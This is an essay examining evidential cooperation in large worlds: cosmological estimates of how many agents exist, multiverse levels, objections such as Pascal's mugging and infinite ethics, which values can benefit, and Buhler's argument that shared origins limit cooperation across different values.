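Ord writes that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue beyond all of these spheres and strongly suspect that space has no edge. Space could still be finite if it closed on itself like the surface of a ball. Ellis's *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* allows for a "small universe", in which light has had time to travel all the way around and astronomers could see all of it, including our own galaxy when it was younger. Otherwise, Ellis argues, the universe is much bigger than the part we observe.

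Cosmologists express the curvature of space as a number, Ω_k. If space has the simplest possible shape, it is finite when Ω_k is negative (a "closed" universe) and infinite when Ω_k is zero ("flat") or positive ("open"). Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. Inflation should have left a curvature far too small for present instruments to detect, according to *SPT-3G D1* (2025), a set of results from the South Pole Telescope.

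| Analysis | Ω_k | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Giarè and colleagues, constant dark energy | 0.0024 ± 0.0011 | open, at 2.2 standard deviations |
| Giarè and colleagues, changing dark energy | 0.0008 or 0.0011, each ± 0.0013 | flat |
| Turner and colleagues, without the microwave background | 0.22 to 0.33, ± 0.1 to 0.15 | open, at about 2 standard deviations |

The last row comes from *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026), which used only supernovae and the spacing of galaxies. The preference for an open universe weakens without the nearer supernovae, and with one of the three samples the central value turns negative. Some years earlier, data from the Planck satellite had pointed to a closed universe. Giarè and colleagues find no robust case for either.

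Measurements of this kind can't establish that space is infinite, because a result of "flat" is always compatible with a very slight curve, but they do set a minimum size for a finite universe. The radius of curvature of a closed space is 14.4 billion light years divided by the square root of |Ω_k|. A value of −0.001, which the figures for changing dark energy don't rule out, would give a radius of about 455 billion light years and a volume more than 4,000 times that of the observable universe. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a much more cautious estimate from 2011, which found with 99 per cent confidence that the whole universe is at least about 7.7 times the size of the observable universe. By Ord's count, that minimum would contain 3 trillion galaxies, or 150 for every one within causal reach.

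### Which kind of multiverse the proposal needs

"Multiverse" can mean quite different things. Tegmark (2007) sorts them into four levels in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* and complains that many people forget to distinguish them.

| Level | What it contains | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| I | More of our own space, beyond the observable universe | Ordinary cosmology |
| II | Other regions with different particles or physical constants | Eternal inflation, a popular but unconfirmed theory in which inflation never stops everywhere |
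| III | The branches of the many-worlds interpretation | One interpretation of quantum mechanics |
| IV | Every mathematically possible world | A philosophical argument |

ECL requires only one of these levels to exist, provided it contains enough agents. Level I is by far the most secure, since it requires only more galaxies beyond those we can observe. We don't know whether Level I is infinite, but ECL doesn't require it to be.

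A Level II multiverse, whose regions have different physical constants, would add agents only where those constants allow life. Level III, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, has more support. Oesterheld cites informal polls in which between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists accepted it. If it were true, there would be agents to cooperate with even if space were small, because branches that split off before life began on Earth may hold civilisations quite unlike ours. Oesterheld also mentions cyclic models, in which the universe repeatedly expands and collapses and the cooperating agents live in different cycles.

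Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every possible world exists, would hurt the case for acausal cooperation more than help it. Every possible choice would be made somewhere whatever anyone decides here, so it would be hard to say why one act is better than another. Oesterheld raises this difficulty himself.

Rees's *Concluding Perspective* argues in steps that places nobody can ever observe are still a subject for science. Some galaxies are too faint for today's telescopes, and others would come into view later if the universe's expansion were slowing. Galaxies that will never come into view came out of the same Big Bang, so it would be odd to call them less real. Rees extends this reasoning to separate universes, though he admits that some people will see a slippery slope. ECL does not need this last step. Someone who believes only in the galaxies that travellers from here could in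 principle see still has about 2 trillion to consider, a hundred times as many as she can affect.

### From galaxies to agents

Counting galaxies is not enough to estimate the number of agents, because nobody knows how often intelligent life arises. In an infinite universe with similar matter throughout, the rate hardly matters, because any chance above zero yields infinitely many civilisations. In a finite universe, the number of civilisations depends heavily on the rate. If a civilisation arises once in every trillion galaxies, a universe of the minimum size has about three civilisations. To hold a billion correlated agents, the same universe would need one for every 3,000 galaxies on average.

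Much more space almost certainly exists, but whether it holds a great many correlated agents depends on life being fairly common or space being far larger than the minimum. Oesterheld adds a prudential argument for acting mostly as if these agents exist. Suppose a woman gives a 50 per cent chance to there being a billion correlated agents and a 50 per cent chance to there being none. Her choice matters so much more in the first case that she should decide mostly with that case in mind. The chance that there are none halves the expected benefit, which is a small loss beside a factor of a billion. The argument doesn't work for every set of values. Someone who cares about average welfare across the universe has more influence if the universe is small, so by the same reasoning she should act as if it is.

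### Adding up weak correlations

Oesterheld expects that most agents have never thought about this kind of cooperation, so he supposes that 99.99 per cent of them don't correlate at all with the agent deciding whether to cooperate. If there are a billion agents in the remaining 0.01 per cent, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if she does, she can expect 10 million more cooperators if she cooperates. At the donation game's payoffs, she would give up 5 dollars and expect to gain 20 million dollars.

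The other agents, nearly 10 trillion of them, will act the same way whatever she chooses. Those who defect regardless give her nothing either way, so they don't affect her comparison between cooperating and defecting. They benefit without contributing, but cooperators serve values rather than particular agents. When a stranger creates art that two art lovers care about, the one who helps others loses nothing if the other never helps anybody. Free riders reduce the gains from cooperation only when cooperators spend resources on values that hardly any cooperator holds.

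### Whether this is a Pascal's mugging

The Pascal's mugging objection can apply to the correlations themselves as well as to a very low credence in EDT, because the influence on any one agent may be far below 1 percentage point and only the enormous number of agents makes up for that.

Oesterheld replies with the example of a box containing a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly holds between 900 and 1,100 blue balls.

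His reply depends on the word "independently". With the billion agents, we can read 1 percentage point as a 1 in 100 chance that an agent's choice goes with hers. The expected number of extra cooperators is 10 million in every row below, but the risk varies greatly between rows.

| How the influences are related | What she can expect |
|---|---|
| All independent | Almost certainly between 9.98 and 10.02 million extra cooperators |
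| 1,000 groups of a million, each group moving as one | About 10 groups, with a 1 in 23,000 chance of none |
| 100 groups of 10 million | One group on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none |
| A single group | A 1 per cent chance of a billion, and a 99 per cent chance of none |

The number of independent groups protects her from the mugger, regardless of how many agents there are. If there were only one group, and the chance were one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, she would be facing the mugger's offer.

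Full independence is hard to believe, because her choice, like Alice's in the embezzlement case, is evidence about how often this kind of deliberation ends in cooperation, and all the agents share that rate. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 45 or 55 per cent. The probability of the higher rate becomes 55 per cent if she cooperates and 45 per cent if she defects. She therefore gives each agent a 50.5 per cent chance of cooperating if she cooperates, and a 49.5 per cent chance if she defects. The difference is 1 percentage point, as before, or 10 million in expectation.

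Yet there will be either about 450 million or about 550 million cooperators, and her cooperating makes the larger number 10 percentage points more likely. This is a gamble, but people accept worse odds when they campaign in an election.

So the reply to the objection can work even if the agents are not independent, as long as the thing they share is reasonably probable. It fails if she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that anyone with other goals deliberates as she does. Adding a trillion more agents would not help, because whether any of them deliberates as she does depends on that same chance.

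### Agents who tend to do the opposite

Her cooperation could also make some agents less likely to cooperate. Learning that one agent had cooperated would then be a reason to expect less cooperation from the others, whereas the evidentialist's wager relies on the ordinary inductive inference that they would be more likely to cooperate. Oesterheld allows that a few eccentrics may reason as she does and then do the opposite, but he doubts that evolution produces many of them.

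An agent also doesn't gain by making herself do the opposite of what the others do, so that she defects while they cooperate. She would have to find out what they chose, and she would have to cooperate whenever they defected. If she already correlates with them, her decision to change herself is also evidence that they are changing themselves in the same way.

It is also mathematically impossible for three agents to all be opposed to one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. To generalize this, we can score each of *n* agents 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The covariance of two agents' scores measures how much they vary together.

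- The variance of a score that can only be 0 or 1 is at most 1/4.
- The variance of the total score is the sum of the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions. A variance cannot be negative.
- The variances add up to at most *n*/4, so the covariances must add up to at least −*n*/4.
- Dividing by *n*(*n* − 1), the average covariance is at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

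At the other extreme, when all agents always agree, the average covariance can be as high as +1/4. If each agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, acausal influence is four times the covariance. With a billion agents, an average agent who cooperates should therefore expect between one fewer and nearly a billion more cooperators among the others than if she defected. Oesterheld takes this as a tentative reason to act as if positive correlations dominate, since an agent's choice has little influence if they don't.

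The limit applies only to the average over everyone, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose there are equal numbers of suffering reducers and art lovers, everyone on the same side chooses alike, and the two sides always choose opposite actions. The covariances within and between the sides nearly cancel, and the average is exactly −1/(4(*n* − 1)), so this pattern is mathematically possible. It would be disastrous for ECL, because a reducer who helped would learn that no art lover was helping. The only reason to doubt the pattern is that it is implausible, and how agents with other values actually decide is a separate question.

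### Infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite and similar throughout, an agent in it correlates with infinitely many others, and adding up values no longer works for comparing their choices. Suppose she and all her counterparts can each gain 1 dollar by defecting or 10 dollars by cooperating. The total is the same infinity either way, so by that measure cooperation is no better than defection.

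The expected number of agents can be infinite even if the universe is finite. Tarsney describes a natural probability distribution over the possible volumes of a finite universe, in which the probability density is proportional to *V*^(−5/3), where *V* is the volume. On that distribution, the universe has only a 1 per cent chance of being more than 1,000 times the minimum volume. But the density falls so slowly that the expected volume is infinite, and so is the expected number of agents if they are spread evenly through space.

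There are three main repairs, and each gives the intuitive answer in the dollar example.

The **expanding regions** method compares two acts by the value inside a sphere as the sphere grows. One act is better if, beyond some size, the sphere always contains more value under that act. A sphere with a million counterparts in it contains 10 million dollars if they cooperate and 1 million if they defect, and the gap widens as the sphere grows. However, moving the same people with the same lives to different places can change which world ranks higher. The method also needs a common space to expand through, which Level I has and the branches of Level III do not.

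**Discounting by complexity** gives each observer a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that picks that observer out. With a suitable coding of the programs, the weights add up to no more than 1, so total value stays finite as long as there is a limit to how much value a single life can have. An observer who takes ten more bits to locate than another counts for 1/1,024 as much. That is hard to defend ethically, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language.

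Nick Bostrom has explored replacing ordinary numbers with the hyperreals, a larger system whose infinite numbers obey normal arithmetic. If ω is an infinite number, such as a count of agents, then ω + 1 and 10ω are both larger than ω. Using the system requires choosing which infinite collections of places count as decisive, and nothing in ethics or physics settles that choice.

Supporters of ECL often reply that infinity raises problems for ethics in general, not just for ECL. In an infinite universe with infinite happiness and infinite suffering, a doctor who saves a patient doesn't change either total, yet nobody concludes that saving the patient is pointless. Oesterheld expects that whatever solution ethicists find will preserve most of the conclusions people draw in finite cases.

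The reply is fair, but the doctor's problem is easier. Her act makes a finite difference, so she can compare the two outcomes by subtracting what they share. Under EDT, a choice correlated with infinitely many others is associated with differences in infinitely many places, which leaves no finite remainder to compare. An agent using EDT therefore needs one of the repairs, despite its drawbacks, while the doctor can often manage without one. Oesterheld thinks it is unclear whether this makes infinite ethics harder or brings a solution closer, since the agent's choice is at least no longer associated with only a finite difference in an infinite world.

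## Working out whose values can take part

Even a billion correlated agents cannot help someone if nothing they do matters to her, and she cannot help them if nothing she does matters to them. Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet before anyone gains by including it in the cooperation:

- It cares about how the world turns out, and not only about its own acts or states of mind.
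- It cares about regions where other cooperators may live.
- Other cooperators can find out enough about what it wants.
- Some of them have the power to give it what it wants.
- Everyone ends up better off than if each had served only its own values.

### Caring about outcomes, here and elsewhere

ECL offers better outcomes in distant places, which mean little to someone whose ethics only covers her own actions. If she has a duty not to lie but doesn't mind whether others lie, no stranger can help her keep it. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2014 survey of philosophers, which Oesterheld cites, 23.6 per cent called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44.1 per cent favoured an ethics of duty or virtue.

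He doesn't think this excludes most people. In the same survey, 68.2 per cent of respondents would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 7.6 per cent would not. People who would never kill anyone also want other people to commit fewer murders, and many who avoid lying dislike it when others lie. A wish for less lying everywhere is a wish about outcomes, so distant agents can serve it just as they can serve a utilitarian's wish for more welfare.

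Indifference to distant places probably excludes more people. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give little to charity and prefer local causes. A reader commenting on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, guessed that much of the scepticism about ECL comes from not caring much about distant events. The reply was that ECL does assume such concern and has less to offer people without it. Finnveden thinks ECL is still relevant to people whose values are only partly universe-wide. He leaves open whether mixed motives make it harder for them to influence agents with entirely universe-wide values.

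### Agents with nothing to gain

Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who live under slightly different laws of physics. They have art, science and humour, and they think about acausal cooperation more readily than humans do. But they care only about Namuhs, and not even about simulated ones. Their bodies could not exist under our physics, so nothing we do could make the world better or worse by their standards. Few people who favour their own species are this strict. Someone who cares mostly about humans and a little about dogs can still gain from what strangers do for dogs.

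His advanced math maximizers want interesting mathematical knowledge to exist, and they gain nothing more from a result once one of them knows it. We know what they want, and they would welcome a new theorem from anywhere. But they are the best mathematicians in the multiverse, so they have probably found, or soon will find, anything we could prove.

In another of his cases, a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible rules one universe, and a king who wants as many staples as possible rules another. Each has 100 tons of steel and cares about both universes, and they make decisions in the same way. For every ton of steel the queen turns into staples, she gives up a ton of paperclips, and the king makes at most a ton of paperclips in return, so neither gains by trading.

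The result changes if doubling the steel used for one purpose doesn't double the value it produces. The table shows the total value each monarch gets from the two universes under three assumptions about how value depends on the tons of steel used in each.

| Value of the paperclips or staples made in one universe | Each monarch makes only their own | Each splits the steel equally |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the tons used | 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
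| Square root of the tons used | 10 | 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1 |
| Square of the tons used | 10,000 | 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 |

One model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses square roots to represent diminishing returns. In that case trade benefits both monarchs, because the first few tons of paperclips in the king's universe are worth more to the queen than the last few in her own. The bottom row resembles a variant of Oesterheld's in which the monarchs become more efficient the more they make, and trade would harm both.

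Oesterheld expects strictly zero-sum cases to be rare, because a given resource usually suits some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous. A more serious worry is that each agent may be best at serving its own values, because it understands them and has practice serving them. He replies that agents with different goals begin by seeking the same things, such as money and political influence, which are useful for almost any purpose. This reply is weaker for spending resources than for acquiring them, because an agent must still turn its resources into something that strangers want, and it knows much less about their wants than about its own.

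### Totals, averages and single instances

How much a universe-wide value gains from cooperation also depends on how it combines what happens in different regions. *Additive values* add up a separate contribution from each region. In Oesterheld's notation, agent *i* has additive values if

*u*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *u*ᵢ,₁(*a*₁) + … + *u*ᵢ,ₙ(*a*ₙ)

where *a*ⱼ is what agent *j* does in its own region and *u*ᵢ,ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) is what that is worth to *i*. The suffering reducer's values are additive if she wants the total amount of suffering to be as small as possible. If a thousand distant agents each prevent one unit of it, she is a thousand units better off, and none of them needs to know what the others did. Total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total welfare, is additive too.

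Under average utilitarianism, if the average covers the whole universe, a cooperator cannot tell how much good she is doing without knowing what other cooperators do. Suppose there are 100 people, each with a welfare of 5. A cooperator who adds 100 people with a welfare of 6 raises the average by 0.5. If a second cooperator does the same, the average rises by only another 0.17.

A large world makes this problem much smaller. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if a large enough "background population" is unaffected by a choice, average utilitarianism converges with an additive view called critical-level utilitarianism. On that view, each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed amount. Suppose *N* people in the background have an average welfare of *w*, and someone adds *m* lives with welfares *w*₁ to *w*ₘ. The average changes by

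[(*w*₁ − *w*) + … + (*w*ₘ − *w*)] / (*N* + *m*)

If *N* is much larger than *m*, the denominator hardly changes when others add lives too. With a million background people at a welfare of 5, each added group of 100 people at 6 raises the average by about 0.0001, however many such groups there are. A group of 100 at 4 lowers it by about as much, so 5 acts as the fixed amount.

Under EDT, the background cannot include correlated agents or the people they affect, because the choice is evidence about what those agents do. But if, as Oesterheld supposes, only 0.01 per cent of agents correlate with the one deciding, there are 9,999 uncorrelated agents for every correlated one. If population follows the same pattern, someone who cares about the average can compare acts almost as if her values were additive. Her effects on the average are all tiny, but this is equally true of the gains and the losses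 from cooperating.

Some values are satisfied by a single instance of something. Oesterheld's example is the wish for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Once a proof exists anywhere, an agent with only this wish has nothing left to gain from anyone.

For something nobody has achieved yet, the chance that at least one of *n* civilisations succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, if each has an independent chance *r*. With a billion civilisations:

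- If *r* is 1 in a million, success somewhere is practically certain without any cooperation.
- If *r* is 1 in a billion, the chance is 63 per cent, and doubling every civilisation's chance raises it to 86 per cent.
- If *r* is 1 in a trillion, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and doubling every civilisation's chance raises it only to 0.2 per cent.

Cooperation therefore makes a large difference only if the achievement is so rare that a world of that size would be expected to contain about one instance. A world with enough agents for ECL may well already contain the one instance needed.

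A value that requires something to happen nowhere is even harder to serve. This follows from its definition, not from the literature. Suppose a man wants there to be no torture anywhere, and a single case is as bad to him as a billion. If cooperation reduced the chance of torture in each of a billion civilisations from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of civilisations with torture would fall from 100 million to 1 million. The chance of there being none would still be practically zero, so he would gain almost nothing, while someone who wanted as few cases as possible would gain a great deal. Partial cooperation can help him only if torture is already so rare that preventing a few cases might end it everywhere.

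### What agents want for places they will never see

Oesterheld distinguishes *near values*, about things close to a person, from *far values*, about distant things. For example, many people favour legalising cannabis but would feel uneasy if their own daughter smoked it regularly. Only far values matter for ECL. A distant agent who wanted to help such a parent should act on the parent's view of legalisation, since the agent can't affect the daughter. Likewise, humans don't need to know how aliens want their own friends to behave.

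Values about regions beyond causal reach need not be moral. Oesterheld, for example, would like distant civilisations to be fascinating as well as happy, and he thinks cooperators should count any such preference that would guide an agent's choices.

Hardly anyone has studied what people want for alien civilisations, so he draws on construal-level theory. According to this psychological theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, socially remote or unlikely, and pay more attention to their central features. If so, attitudes to one kind of distant thing may be evidence of attitudes to another. In a 2013 study, Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana. Participants tended to support a change if they expected it to make people more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime,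 poverty or technology mattered less, or only in a few contexts.

If distant agents have similar far values, a cooperator should perhaps promote kindness more than a utilitarian otherwise would. Oesterheld offers this only as an illustration. The study didn't ask about overall welfare, so participants may have valued kindness as a sign of it. People from different religions may also mean different things by "moral".

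The theory has since done badly in large replications. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. The study measured whether people chose to describe actions by their purpose, which counts as abstract, or by their steps. The table gives the effects of distance in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the theory.

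| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social distance | no suitable study | −0.27 |
| Unlikelihood | no suitable study | 0.03 |

The negative effect of social distance disappeared once Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative the answers sounded. They tested only one measure of abstraction, but other evidence points the same way. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate with samples two and a half times the original size.

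These results remove most of the reason for extending Bain and colleagues' findings about attitudes from 2050 to other galaxies, though they don't show that the findings were wrong about 2050. They also weaken Oesterheld's suggestion that far values should be easier for strangers to satisfy because such values concern central features instead of details. His claim that only far values count rests on where the effects of cooperation occur, so it doesn't depend on the psychology.

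### Helping agents who cannot help in return

In Oesterheld's *donation ladder*, a long line of players decide in similar ways. Each can either take 2 dollars or give 5 dollars to the next player, and nobody knows her own position. The recipient can never repay the giver, even if everyone plays again. But a player almost certainly has someone before her, whose choice correlates with hers. She should give if her acausal influence on the probability that this person gives is more than 40 percentage points.

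The same reasoning applies to a man called Luca, who believes that ordinary computation cannot produce consciousness and so doesn't care what happens in universes that an ordinary computer could simulate. Their inhabitants can still reason about cooperation, and may care about his universe. He can easily help them, but nothing they do in their own universes matters to him. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help them anyway, because this makes it more likely that agents he cannot help will serve his values. Oesterheld would also help cooperators who don't know that other universes exist and so cooperate only within their own.

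One-way help can break down when players know their positions. The first player in the ladder has nobody before her, so she has no reason to give. The second player can work this out, so she has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning can continue down the line. *Updateless reasoning* avoids this by keeping to the policy that looked best beforehand, since every player would have chosen a policy of giving before she learned her position.

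Oesterheld argues that ECL requires helping only fellow cooperators, so the compromise utility function, a weighted sum of values for cooperators to pursue, can leave out agents who never cooperate in this way. If a cooperator excludes them, she has evidence that others exclude them too, which doesn't hurt her because she isn't one of them. Narrower rules are risky because if she also refused to help cooperators who can't help her, she would have reason to expect the same refusal from agents she can't help.

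Wild animals cannot reason about acausal cooperation, so they have no claim to help under ECL in their own right. They benefit only if some cooperators care about them, as the suffering reducer does.

### Getting other agents' values slightly wrong

A cooperator who wants to help strangers may misunderstand what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are *fragile*, meaning that acting on a slightly mistaken version of them can ruin the result. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except the dislike of boredom and so might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. If alien values are this fragile too, help from someone who has never met an alien is likely to be worthless.

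Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile but thinks they are less so than Yudkowsky suggests. He argues that a future of repetitive happiness would still be much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own concern about suffering may influence this judgement. He points out that Yudkowsky was writing about AI, where the main difficulty is getting a system to care about human values at all, whereas cooperators already want to help and only lack knowledge. A cooperator can also help any of a great many agents, while an AI's designers usually want it to have the values of one particular species or group.

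How much this last difference helps depends on how values are distributed. If values form small clusters with gaps between them, a near miss serves values nobody holds. If they vary continuously, it still benefits cooperators whose values differ slightly from those of the intended ones.

Suppose a billion cooperators are divided equally among a million value systems, each so fragile that help meant for one is useless to the rest. Each cooperator can produce 1 unit for her own values or try to produce 100 for someone else's. Suppose also that her choice is equally strong evidence about every other cooperator's choice, whatever their values.

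| What the cooperators do | Average units for each value system |
|---|---|
| All serve their own values | 1,000 |
| All try to help others, and every attempt serves values that some cooperators hold | 100,000 |
| The same, but only 1 attempt in 50 does so | 2,000 |
| The same, but only 1 attempt in 200 does so | 500 |

Helping is better as long as more than 1 attempt in 100 serves values that cooperators hold. The number of value systems makes no difference, because with ten times as many, each would receive a tenth as much help but would also have a tenth as many holders working for it. So fragility alone doesn't defeat the proposal, but it could if the space between clusters is mostly empty.

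Oesterheld says that his sketches of both distributions have no factual basis. On Earth he expects clusters, since many people follow the moral views of the Bible or the Quran and far fewer follow a mixture. But he thinks the clusters are partly historical accidents. Elsewhere, the Bible may require fasting during Ramadan, and a large enough multiverse would contain all such variations. He guesses that they would be about as common as the clusters we know. The guess matters because if the variations are extremely rare, most near misses will still help hardly anyone.

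Some values may also be less fragile than others. Finnveden describes a view on which a future has to get many specifically human things right to be good, while suffering is enough to make it bad, so many more aliens may share a person's concern about suffering than her idea of a good future. If ten times as many did, but they correlated with her half as strongly on average, ECL would make reducing suffering five times as valuable relative to working towards that good future. Strangers might then also find it easier to help someone who wants to reduce suffering than someone who values interesting art, because they would have to guess what she finds interesting.

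## Judging whether agents with other values decide as you do

A suffering reducer can trade with art lovers only if her choice is evidence about theirs. If nearly everyone whose decisions match hers also wants less suffering, then under ECL she should reduce suffering, as she would have done anyway. Even people who accept evidential reasoning and believe the universe is full of agents disagree about how often agents with different values make matching decisions.

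### One way of deciding, many possible goals

Oesterheld considers the objection that an agent correlates only with very close copies of herself, who would share most of her values. He doubts this because decision theories, as currently understood, are compatible with a very wide range of minds. An agent who follows EDT can estimate probabilities by many different methods and want almost anything.

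Moral realism raises a similar worry. Moral realists think that moral facts are as real as scientific ones, and some also believe that every rational agent who studied morality would come to accept the same truths. If so, everyone rational enough to practise ECL might end up with the same values and have nothing to trade. Oesterheld's main reply is that a decision theory is a method for achieving goals and does not determine which goals to have. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree about taking non-causal considerations into account but want quite different things.

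He illustrates this with 20 sadists, who enjoy nothing except torturing people. They play the donation game, but the payoffs are hours with a victim instead of dollars. As before, each gets more if they all cooperate than if they all defect. Sadists whose decisions correlate strongly enough should therefore cooperate, for the same reason kind people should, even though it would be morally much better if they defected.

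Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended a similar view, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, but trade depends on which are common. Oesterheld accepts this distinction. He expects values and ways of deciding to be correlated to some extent across the universe, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make much difference. He also wonders whether cooperators would cluster by how strongly they correlate with one another, which would matter most if the strongest correlations were between agents with the same values.

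### Which reasons two agents share

There is no precise rule for when two decisions correlate, but people judge such things every day. In one of Oesterheld's examples, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it. Later, Bob injures his left arm. Anyone who saw what Anna did will expect Bob to bandage his left arm, not his right. Anna's action is evidence about Bob's because they share a reason, which is to stop the bleeding.

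An action done for a particular reason is no evidence of how agents will act if that reason doesn't matter to them. If a woman cooperates because the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) convinced her, she learns nothing from this about whether people who reject the argument will cooperate, so it would be pointless to cooperate on those grounds with 19 players who make fun of the idea.

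It is less clear how generally to describe a reason. Suppose a player called Dennis wants everyone in the donation game to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no interest in his name, but they share his wish to be the exception. If he acts on that wish, he should expect a player called Dana to make an exception for herself. Oesterheld gets this result by describing Dennis's reason in general terms, without his name.

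The suffering reducer's reason for promoting art can also be described in two ways. If her reason is that strangers will then relieve suffering, art lovers don't share it, and her decision correlates only with those of other suffering reducers. If her reason is that strangers will then serve her values, whatever those are, art lovers have a matching reason, so her decision correlates with theirs too.

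Oesterheld compares this to a difficulty with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells a person to act only on rules that she could want everyone to follow. To apply it, she has to know which rule she is acting on, and nobody has a precise account of how to find out. He thinks questions about correlation do have correct answers, which would follow from a complete theory of decision-making and of how agents should learn about a world they are part of, but nobody has such a theory.

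### Buhler's argument from shared origins

Jim Buhler wrote *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* in June 2023. He accepts that everyone should practise ECL in theory but denies that it should change what any human does. He noted at the time that he was stating his views more strongly than he held them. When he later published the essay, he warned that it might no longer reflect his views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better. But he sets out his premises one at a time, which makes them easy to examine.

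His example is a young woman called Alice (not the embezzler), who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale. She hears about ECL and wonders whether to work for a compromise between her values and those of correlated agents. Buhler thinks this should change her plans only if three conditions hold:

- A fair number of the agents correlated with her have different values.
- She can find out what those values are and how common each one is among these agents, at least well enough for some rules of thumb.
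- She knows of actions that would serve the compromise better than her original plan would.

He concentrates on the second condition. Alice initially knows nothing about these agents, so he thinks she should assume the condition fails and carry on as before until she has a good reason not to. He calls this the *no-big-deal prior*.

A supporter of ECL might say that the agents correlated with Alice are a fair sample of everyone in the universe who is willing to cooperate in this way. Buhler grants that Oesterheld has found some clues about what that larger group wants. He denies that Alice's correlated agents are a fair sample of it, for two reasons:

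- If two agents make matching decisions, this is most likely because they share an origin, such as genes, experiences or the way their minds are built. It is much less likely that they came to resemble each other independently.
- An origin that makes two agents decide alike probably also has a large influence on what they value.

If both premises are true, an agent whose decisions match Alice's is unlikely to have the values of a randomly chosen cooperator.

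Buhler thinks the second premise is obvious and defends the first. In his view, two agents' decisions match only if the agents (1) accept compatible decision theories, (2) process information so similarly that the same evidence would lead them to the same beliefs about whether their decisions match, and (3) have seen compatible evidence. He thinks Oesterheld often writes as if the first requirement were enough. Oesterheld takes the many ways followers of EDT can estimate probabilities as a sign that they can be very different minds, but under Buhler's second requirement these differences would prevent their decisions from matching.

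People have trouble meeting these requirements even with themselves from one day to the next. How Alice responds to a new fact may depend on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. Buhler writes that on an ambitious day he would work out the conditions for a match, look for evidence that he and the other player met them, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would assume that a match was too unlikely to be worth investigating, and defect.

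Buhler then asks the reader to imagine Alice playing a single prisoner's dilemma after lunch, either against herself before lunch or against a cooperator from somewhere in the universe with whom she shares no origin. Almost everyone would expect her decision to match her earlier self's, and Buhler thinks anyone who does has accepted his first premise. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features.

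### How much shared origins can explain

Moods may weaken a correlation without destroying it. Buhler treats matching as all or nothing for simplicity, but ECL works with small changes in probability. Suppose two agents would always reach the same answer if both deliberated carefully, with either answer equally likely, but each is in a careless mood half the time and then answers at random. Each agent's acausal influence on the other falls from 100 percentage points to 25, still far more than ECL needs when there are many agents. Moods also weaken the correlation between agents who share values, so they aren't evidence that Alice has less influence on agents with different values.

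The lunch comparison doesn't establish the first premise, because it concerns one pair of agents at a time and the premise is about where most matches come from. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the 8 billion people on Earth correlates with Alice, but only 1 in 10,000 of 10 trillion distant agents does. Any given human is then a hundred times as likely to correlate with her as any given distant agent, yet she has a billion correlated agents far away and only 80 million on Earth. Most of her correlated agents would be human only if the rate among distant agents were below 1 in 125,000. Buhler may well believe that it is, since he finds independent matches extremely contrived.

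Alice also has nothing to gain from trading with her earlier self, because the two want the same things. Except in other branches of the many-worlds interpretation, agents beyond her causal reach share hardly any history with her, so any who resemble her must have become similar independently. For these agents, the argument's second premise must instead be that whatever led them to decide as Alice does also gave them values similar to hers.

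This revised premise has some merit. A species might learn to reason carefully about cooperation because its members lived in groups and depended on one another, and that way of life could also make them care about suffering. But it could still leave plenty of room for disagreement. Humans share an origin, yet some, such as Yudkowsky and Tomasik, arrived at similar views on decision theory with quite different values. This example is only modest evidence, because two people who agree in print may still decide differently.

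### Whether the other values can be known

Buhler considers two ways to repair the case for ECL. One is to concede that many of Alice's correlated agents share her values, and to claim only that the rest are a fair sample of cooperators. He replies that the rest must still have reached matching decisions by one of a few narrow routes, and that it would be very surprising if agents were equally likely to take those routes whatever their values. Alice would also need to estimate how many of her correlated agents have different values, and he knows of no way to do that.

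The other fix is to identify every way an agent could come to decide as Alice does, and predict what agents who got there in each way would value. Buhler thinks this would take simulations accurate enough to follow the effects of tiny differences. Running them would probably use more resources than Alice could gain by trading, and the results would cover only the agents correlated with her, not those correlated with anyone else.

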